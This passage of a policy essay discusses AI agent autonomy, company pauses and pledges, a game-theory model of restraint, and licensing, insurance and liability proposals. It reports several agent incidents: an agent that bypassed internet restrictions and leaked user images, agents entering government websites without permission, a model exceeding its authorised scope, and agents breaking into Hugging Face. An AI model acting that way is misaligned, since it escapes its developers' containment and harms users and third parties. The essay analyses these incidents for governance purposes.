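
They then considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values. They judged that the risk grows for nine of them, including safety, privacy and security. For the other five, such as efficiency, more autonomy can bring benefits as well as risks. They draw the line at the top level for security reasons. At the four lower levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes and runs its own code, so it can open a route to outsiders that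 nobody foresaw.

One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The incident is a good reason to keep a person in charge of a rare and irreversible decision, but a weaker reason to have a person check the thousands of small steps that a coding agent takes.

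Mitchell and colleagues also respond to people who want full autonomy. Some hope it would teach us about human intelligence or make up for human error. Others see it as part of artificial general intelligence, which they expect to help with hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system, and they found "no clear benefit" in giving up all control.

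A second paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), took the same position five months later, but the industry did not. The coding agents that most professional programmers now use every week write and run code, which is how Mitchell and colleagues' sample code defines the top level of autonomy. Their makers can answer that they confine the agents to certain files and programs, so the agents don't act beyond preset limits. The norm then depends on the confinement working, and OpenAI's failed in July 2026.

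### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Until 2026 the clearest promise to stop came from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge allowed Anthropic to build any kind of agent once the protections were ready, so it didn't restrict autonomy as such.

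Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new policy relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews. By 8 July Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times.

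The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as replacing hard barriers with the company's own judgement that a model's benefits exceed its risks. He still prefers a company that withdraws a promise openly to one that breaks it silently. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since a company that stops alone can't do much about its rivals. But a promise to stop can also persuade rivals that it is safe for them to stop, and Anthropic's promise could no longer do that once the company had dropped it because rivals had made no such promise. The episode also showed that the pledge was only weakly binding, because Anthropic could rewrite it.

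### Staff ask for brakes

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). They were worried that companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

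The statement did not commit anyone to stop work. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down in case that became necessary. The biologists who signed Paul Berg's letter in 1974, by contrast, had promised to postpone experiments themselves. The AI employees had a reason to promise less, because a colleague can easily replace a programmer who stops work on a model, whereas a biologist could postpone an experiment alone.

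### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI stopped some work after the July break-in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was concerned about both security and alignment (whether the models pursue what their developers intend). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused training of models for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

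The next pause, by OpenAI, went further. In September an agent in a training exercise found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and users' images leaked as a result. Other agents had entered government websites without permission. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, gives these incidents as the reason for the pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as stopping training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. "Tool use" here means that a model operates other software, such as a browser, which makes it an agent. The term is unrelated to keeping AI as a tool. OpenAI therefore kept its best models from acting as agents for a while, though it presented this as a safety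 measure and not as a decision about what to build. At the end of November, Webtekno reported that it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This cost OpenAI more than the August pause, because the company gave up sales of a finished product. The reason was also close to the concern behind the tool-only norm, since the agent had done more than its users asked. But OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved, and could still release a version that behaved better.

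### Pacing without pausing

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry and might outrun people's ability to understand the results. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

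His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, endorsed the essay too. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research would not slow and that companies could at most withhold new abilities from the public.

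Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He had thought a pause pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. His plan is for safer agents that people would examine more closely before release.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to offer shares to the public. Amodei's answer to such doubts is that the evaluators could confirm that a company had kept its word. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have stopped short of giving evaluators full employee-like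 access because they have trade secrets to protect.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None gave up a product, and nobody could take a company to court for ignoring the accord.

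### The delay of November

Two months later Amodei announced the longest delay with a stated length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, by at least six weeks and had paused releases of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model in research to make later models more capable.

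Amodei said that the delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses, was not caused by an incident. He has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's Spanish-language *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he called such measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. He may have been wary of repeating the 2023 promise.

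Of these measures, the 14-day wait has most to do with autonomy, because it keeps people involved in at least one kind of work, but its effect is modest. If a developer finished a new model every 90 days, Anthropic's rule would still let each model help build its successor for 76 of those days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On that schedule, a 90-day wait would prevent any model from helping with its immediate successor. Neither rule requires a person to direct the research after the wait ends.

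On the same day, OpenAI published an essay proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI did not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

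Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Customers who wanted a newer model than Anthropic or OpenAI would sell them could get one from Google.

### A refusal that was about autonomy

Anthropic also turned down work because it would have given AI too much independence. It refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and that nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the pressure.

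This refusal is closer to the tool-only norm than any of the pauses, because better testing alone would not remove Anthropic's objection to a weapon that acts without a person's control. But it was narrow, since Anthropic kept selling agents for almost everything else.

| Step | What the company gave up | For how long | How outsiders could check | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's statements | Timing, to improve containment |
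| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and software use by its best models | Unclear whether it has ended | OpenAI's statements, though it had promised to admit evaluators | Containment, and autonomy for a while |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Open-ended | OpenAI's statements | Timing |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Evaluators inside the company | Timing |
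| Anthropic, new models | Help with research on later models | 14 days for each model | Evaluators inside the company | Autonomy, in AI research only |
| Anthropic, military use | Sales for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | No stated end | The Pentagon, as the customer | Autonomy |

### A game with two developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem where each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating.

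Suppose two developers must each decide whether to deploy agents or abstain and sell only tools. The invented figures below show what one developer gets from each choice, depending on what its rival does. They reflect everything it cares about, such as profit and the danger of living in a world full of agents.

| | Rival abstains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Developer abstains | 8 | 2 |
| Developer deploys | 10 | 5 |

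If its rival abstains, a developer gets 10 by deploying and 8 by abstaining. If its rival deploys, it gets 5 by deploying and 2 by abstaining. Each developer therefore deploys whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 5 when they could have had 8. Exchanging promises doesn't change this by itself, because either developer still gains 2 by breaking its promise while the other keeps its promise. Anthropic's explanation in February in effect described the position of the lone abstainer, who gets 2.

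Now suppose that expected damages, higher insurance premiums, a worse reputation or the loss of good staff reduce the value of deploying agents by L. Deploying is worth 10 − L if the rival abstains and 5 − L if it doesn't.

| Cost L | Deploying if the rival abstains (abstaining brings 8) | Deploying if the rival deploys (abstaining brings 2) | What each developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | Deploys |
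| 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | Copies its rival |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | Abstains |

Once liability L exceeds 2, if both developers are abstaining, neither has a reason to deploy. Once it exceeds 3, abstaining is best whatever the rival does, so the developers don't need to trust each other. Between 2 and 3, both abstaining and both deploying are stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. In that range, a professional norm can make liability sufficient by leading each developer to expect the other to abstain. The same liability would fail if each expected the other to deploy.

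How much a developer must trust its rival depends on L. If p is the probability that the rival abstains, abstaining is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), and deploying is worth 10p + 5(1 − p) − L. Abstaining is better when p is greater than 3 − L. If L is 2.8, a developer needs to be more than 20% sure that its rival will abstain, but if L is 2.2, it needs to be more than 80% sure. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which amounts to not knowing p. Outside evaluators could raise p if they had enough access to report that a rival had stopped.

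If one deployer is enough to leave every abstainer with a payoff of 2, a developer has to trust all its rivals to hold back, which is harder when there are more of them. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will is 66% with four rivals and 43% with eight. At a cost of 2.5, a developer needs that chance to be above 50%, so the norm would survive among five developers but collapse among nine.

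Penalties for abstaining have the opposite effect to L. If a developer counts treatment like the Pentagon's of Anthropic as a loss of 1, the two thresholds rise from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4.

Developers also face this choice again with each new model, which can help sustain abstention. A developer that breaks a joint abstention gains 2 immediately, but loses 3 in every later round if its rival then deploys too. A developer that cares enough about later rounds would keep abstaining even if L were zero. This fails if nobody can see the breach, or if one round's lead is so large that the winner no longer needs to worry about the others. Recursive self-improvement might produce such a lead, which gives supporters of restraint a reason to act before it arrives.

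Nobody knows the real payoffs, and the companies disagree about them. Amodei doesn't believe liability alone is enough to ensure safety, so in the game's terms he presumably thinks L is too small. He wants the law to require all the leading developers to comply, because he thinks a single company that didn't could endanger the public.

### Levers that biologists had

In the 1970s, a norm among biologists was supported by institutions that AI lacks. No single funder has the position in AI that NIH had in gene splicing. The commercial stakes also differ, since nobody had yet sold a product made by gene splicing in 1974. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News, and its new shareholders have bought into a company that earns money from agents. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic put its potential market at $30 trillion.

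Biologists also worked under employers and grant reviewers who shared their standards and could punish a breach, as they did with Martin Cline. A doctor can lose the right to practise, but a programmer needs no licence, and no professional body can bar one from building agents. Buterin condemned Sigil Wen's self-funding Automaton in February, but Wen faced little beyond disapproval on social media.

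Open-weight models are a further difficulty, because a company that abstains from building an agent can't stop others from turning its published model into one. In the summer of 2026, much of the industry was arguing over open models. According to Willison, Anthropic did not sign a letter defending them, and three days later it published its own position, which warned of misuse but said the company had "never advocated for a ban". Some forms of restraint do survive publication. Moonshot AI left advanced hacking material out of Kimi 3.1's training data, and that omission carries over to every copy of the model, although someone with enough skill and data could train the ability back in. Autonomy is harder to leave out, because a short loop of ordinary code can supply it.

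### Staff pressure and competition law

AI companies depend on a small number of people who could work elsewhere, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei uses this. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, but the mechanism is believable, and the July statement suggests that many employees care about the subject.

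Employee pressure would make it harder for companies to deploy agents only if employees objected to agents. Those who signed in July were mostly concerned about speed, while those who signed the letter on military AI were concerned about weapons and surveillance. There is little sign of staff refusing to work on coding agents, which many of them use. Staff paid partly in shares could also lose money if their company holds back while Google does not.

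Competition law makes it harder for companies to act together because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. Such agreements usually leave customers with less choice and higher prices. Two developers who signed a contract not to release autonomous agents might have to defend it in court, even if their motives were good. Amodei wants companies to set safety standards together while legislators are still at work, but he acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The biologists at Asilomar did not face this problem because they were agreeing on how to do research, not on what to sell.

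A developer can lawfully decide on its own to abstain and announce it, as Anthropic did with its delay, hoping others will follow. In the game, that developer gets a payoff of 2 until they do. If governments allowed companies to make a joint agreement, both could move to a payoff of 8, but officials would then have to decide which agreements to allow and which companies to include.

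## Do these routes amount to licensing under another name?

A government that let AI companies agree to hold back would have to decide which companies could join. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an authority with a much wider power, to decide who could build advanced AI at all. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that he proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could take a licence away. The law firm Pillsbury names four senators, three Democrats and a Republican, who supported a federal AI agency. Supporters of d/acc want to avoid such an agency, but an insurer or auditor could have much the same power if its refusal could stop a developer.

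### The licensing debate of 2023

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with many contributors connected to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority to enforce them, possibly through licences. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that the proposal would concentrate power.

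He compares a general-purpose model to a computer. Nobody can guarantee that a computer will never help a criminal, so an authority that required models to be safe could approve them only for use through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster, which would increase the company's lead. Newcomers would need permission to catch up. The board that granted permission would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and the licensed companies would have a strong incentive to try to control it.

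Open models could not qualify for a licence because, even if volunteers trained one exactly as a licensed company had, anyone who downloaded it could retrain it for another purpose. Howard also doubted that licences would contain the danger. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and gamers could pool their graphics chips over the internet to train a new model, so an authority would have to monitor personal computers.

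Howard cites the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who listed five risks of letting only a handful of companies build the best models. Everyone who relied on those models would be exposed to the same security flaws and mistaken decisions. The companies could set the limits of acceptable speech and influence people's opinions. They could also get their regulators to serve the industry instead of the public.

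Howard's case against a single board has held up better than his view of what governments should regulate. He wanted rules on how people use models, and none on how companies develop them, because a model does nothing until somebody connects it to something. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was only testing them. If the test counts as a use, then rules on use would apply inside the laboratory. Howard also accepted some advance checks, since he wanted safety audits before anyone connected AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure.

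### Permission or an emergency stop?

Altman had dropped the idea of a licensing agency by May 2025, when he told senators to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since moved partway back. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models. But the Center's role would be "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that a developer could release its model anyway if the Center missed a deadline.

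In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's current position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wants mandatory national rules for a handful of rich laboratories, with start-ups and small developers exempt, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model, but only through a court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably and soon cause damage above $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer.

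The FRONTIER Act would go further. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed licensing in Altman's original sense, under a framework modelled on the supervision of national banks. She has not introduced it as a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

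| Proposal | Does a release need approval? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Yes, above a capability threshold | A new licensing agency |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No, but testing is compulsory | Not the agency that tests it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but audits are compulsory | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
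| Jayapal, October 2026 | Yes, if the system is high-risk | A new federal authority |

Jayapal would also require every AI company to hold a charter. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself, renewed every ten years.

An emergency power is weaker than a licence because a developer may go ahead unless the government intervenes. But thezvi thinks that if a test result were alarming enough, the government would step in with or without legal authority, and the companies would go along with it. Dean Ball, the policy writer whose ideas shaped SB 813, fears that testing could become a "de facto mandatory permitting/licensing system" if officials do it in secret, because outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety recommendation from an order.

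Critics of regulation still raise Howard's point about capture. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that some people close to the White House say the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs. Anthropic's proposal partly answers this criticism, because its rules would cover only companies that build very large models and also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The criticism would be stronger if legislators later lowered those thresholds, or if customers began asking small suppliers for the same reports.

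Open models still have many defenders. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warned of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services that they can't inspect or change. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta were among the more than one hundred signatories of the 2026 letter that Anthropic didn't sign. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found nobody who admitted to leading the opposition to open models, though it says the industry expects these models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

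### How a private refusal could stop a developer

Saparning (2026) openly wants private companies to enforce a licence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a certificate for each use of an AI system in a particular place and field. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records, and the system would have to reach the required score on all five. If the pass mark were 80, an invoice agent that scored 74 on human control and 95 on everything else would fail.

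Hospitals, ports and insurers could look up the certificate, and the issuer could withdraw it if the system changed or caused an accident. Saparning expects insurers to require it first and legislators to write it into law later. An uncertified system would be "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable". He also expects all major uses of AI to pass through one scoring system, and sees the resulting market power as a business advantage. This is one researcher's proposal, and he reports no trial of it.

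Saparning regulates each use of a model and not its development, the same distinction Howard made. But regulating uses doesn't by itself avoid licensing, since the furniture maker could not have an agent pay its suppliers until an assessor had approved the arrangement.

Weil does not propose a single certificate, but his compulsory insurance could also stop a developer who cannot afford the premium, which he calls "the system working". The government would still license the verifiers, which under his scheme would be insurers. If a developer must have cover and no other insurer will sell it, an insurer's refusal has the same effect as a refused licence. Supporters of decentralised enforcement can offer four replies.

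**There would be several gatekeepers.** Suppose each insurer has a 30% chance of wrongly turning down a careful start-up. If five insurers judge it independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. With two insurers it is 9%. If all five copy one standard, and that standard has a 30% chance of wrongly failing the start-up, the chance that all five refuse is again 30%.

Insurers have good reasons to share standards, since doing so saves money and pools scarce data. Trout and colleagues recommend this. If insurers all require the same official certificate, they can also all refuse the same applicant. Weil notes that aviation insurers have long required aircraft to be airworthy, which usually means that the owner needs the aviation authority's certificate. An owner whom the authority has refused therefore gains little by trying another insurer.

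Extra gatekeepers help only if the developer can choose among them. Saparning would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end a system's authorisation. If each had an independent 30% chance of refusing, the system would be blocked 66% of the time.

**Insurers put a price on a project that a licensing agency could forbid.** A developer facing a high premium can decide whether the project is worth the cost, and can lower the premium by taking more care. But a premium that is trivial for one company can be unaffordable for another. The middle of the range that insurers gave Trout was 8% of the coverage limit. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $40 million a year, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales but two-thirds of revenue for one with $60 million.

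An insurer may also set the wrong premium. Suppose a project brings in $30 million a year and causes an average of $10 million of harm. At a premium of $10 million, it would go ahead. An insurer that knew little about the technology might charge $40 million, and the project would stop even though its benefits exceeded its harm. Weil's answer is that the developer could earn a lower premium by letting testers examine the system. That is reasonable, but an agency can also tell a refused applicant what to fix. For d/acc, a high premium can even be worse than a veto, because it would leave the market to the companies that could pay, while a ban on a dangerous kind of AI agent would stop large and small companies alike.

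**In Weil's plan, insurers rather than officials would judge the technology.** This limits the damage if officials misunderstand AI, which is one of Buterin's worries about central authority. It protects less against officials who want to influence the result. Insurers depend on regulators for their licences and often for approval of their prices and policy wording, so a regulator can press them without issuing any rule about AI. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that the National Rifle Association, a gun owners' group, had a plausible claim that a New York regulator had violated its free speech rights by pressing insurers to drop it. A court can punish such pressure only if somebody finds out about it and sues.

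**A developer could insure itself.** Most American states let large employers do this for workplace injuries if they show that they can pay. A similar rule for AI would let a developer operate without any insurer's approval by setting money aside. A $500 million deposit would be 1% of the value of a developer worth $50 billion, but more than a start-up worth $200 million could provide.

Self-insurance would also remove the outside inspector and add no new money to back the developer's promises. Trout's stricter mandate therefore bars developers from using their own insurance subsidiaries. A way out that is easy enough to protect developers from a hostile insurer would also let careless developers avoid inspection.

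### Five questions for each case

How close a route comes to licensing depends on the answers to five questions. The table splits Buterin's proposal, compulsory insurance and the biologists' second episode into parts because the answers differ within each case.

| Case | Permission beforehand? | Who can refuse? | Can a refused party go elsewhere? | What happens to those who ignore the rule? | Who approves the gatekeeper? |
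|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's liability | No | Nobody, though a court can order a defendant to stop | It can appeal against an order | They pay damages | The government that appoints the judges, or voters |
| Buterin's hardware pause | Yes, every week, for all locked hardware at once | Any of three international bodies | No | Their machines stop | Governments that agree on the lock |
| Aguirre's caps and licences | Yes, for the most capable systems and large clusters | A national authority, or the chips' "governor" | Only outside the agreement | Authorities can shut down their chips or systems | Governments, later by treaty |
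| Lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in | No | Only a court, by injunction | It can appeal | Penalties, and damages if a victim sues | The state |
| Voluntary AI insurance | No | Each insurer | Yes, or it can go uninsured | They pay their own losses | State insurance regulators |
| Nuclear insurance | Yes, a licence and a policy | The NRC, or the only liability insurer | No | They can't lawfully run a reactor | The federal government and state insurance regulators |
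| Weil's mandate | Yes, a policy | Each insurer | Yes, if insurers compete and judge separately | They break the law | The government, on finances and conduct |
| SB 813 | No | An IVO can decline or criticise | Yes, to another IVO, or it can skip the audit | A victim's lawyer may mention the missing audit | A California agency |
| Gene splicing rules | Yes, for scientists with federal money | NIH or the university's committee | To private money, except where a city had its own rules | They lose grants | The federal government |
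| Heritable editing in the US | Yes, for a trial | The FDA, which may not consider applications | Abroad | They break the law | Congress |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Funders | To private money | They lose their standing and perhaps federal funds | The governments and foundations that give the money |
| AI developers' own pauses | No | Only the developer | Not applicable | At most, criticism and lost staff | Nobody |

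Nuclear insurance is the clearest case of licensing in the table, and Aguirre's plan is close to it. In both, a developer or operator needs permission and can get it from only one source. Heritable editing is an odd case because the FDA can block it but cannot approve it. Weil's mandate could count as licensing or not, because its entry in the fourth column depends on how many insurers would take part, which a legislature cannot decide for them.

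A "no" in the second column can also change without a new law. SB 813 requires no audit, but a developer would in effect need one if juries treated skipping it as careless and large customers refused to buy without it. IVOs would then decide who could sell to those customers.

### What a supporter of d/acc could accept

Buterin objects to authorities that gain power, make mistakes that affect everyone or exempt their own armies. These objections don't rule out every form of pressure, and they apply differently to liability, norms, voluntary standards, safe harbours and mandates.

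Liability on its own is the easiest route to accept, because it has no gatekeeper unless a court grants an injunction, and a judge's mistake mostly affects one defendant.

Liability can still hurt small developers, because a lawsuit costs money even if they win it. In April 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, Howard warned that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable, only big businesses "with well funded legal teams" could make them. That is a good argument for holding users liable first, as Buterin prefers. Under Aguirre's strict liability rule, a volunteer who published a highly capable model could owe the whole cost of a stranger's accident. A volunteer with few assets might publish it anyway, but a university or a charity with a reputation and an endowment probably would not.

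Norms also fit Buterin's reasons, and he used one when he told Sigil Wen that the Automaton was wrong. A small developer pays no fees to follow a norm. But nobody elects the people who decide what is respectable, and a newcomer can't appeal against their disapproval. An open-source group could comply with a norm against fully autonomous agents by leaving out certain code, but a norm that treated publishing weights as reckless would exclude open-source developers altogether and benefit the largest closed companies.

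Voluntary standards are acceptable as long as developers can ignore them and still find customers. The fixed cost of an assessment is the main problem for small firms. An audit costing $200,000 a year takes 0.02% of revenue from a company with $1 billion in AI sales, but 20% from one with $1 million. Volunteers who give their model away have no revenue to pay for it. Their certificate would also be weak evidence about copies that other people had changed, which is Howard's old objection to licences. Assessing each finished product would suit open models better, because the company selling the product could pay.

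Safe harbours are harder to judge, since a developer may refuse one but then faces greater liability. Suppose an agent's developer can expect to pay $5 million a year in damages, or $1 million with a certificate that costs $500,000 a year. A developer that makes $20 million a year before these costs would still make $15 million without the certificate, so it could stay in business. One that makes $4 million would make $2.5 million with the certificate and lose $1 million without it. For the smaller developer, an assessor's refusal to certify would in effect be a ban. Stricter liability outside the harbour puts more developers in that position.

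The kind of test matters as much as the size of the reward. Aguirre's safe harbour for systems that use little computation requires only credible figures, but his others require an approved safety case, which brings back a gatekeeper. A supporter of d/acc should prefer a numerical test, which would also protect most small and open-source projects. But numerical tests are less accurate, as Buterin noticed with DeepSeek's cheap but excellent model.

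Mandates are the hardest case. Their supporters usually protect small developers with thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). An open model that earned little would be exempt, however capable it was. Without such an exemption, the publisher of an open model would have to insure against the acts of people it couldn't monitor, even if the model earned nothing.

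Buterin would accept some compulsion, such as a hardware pause that couldn't single anyone out. For the same reason, a supporter of d/acc might accept compulsory insurance if every large developer paid a published rate and no insurer could turn one away. Some American car insurance schemes for high-risk drivers work roughly like this, since insurers must share the customers none of them wants. But if the rate ignored how careful a developer was, the developer would lose its reason to be careful, and if the rate rewarded care, somebody would have to judge how careful each developer was.
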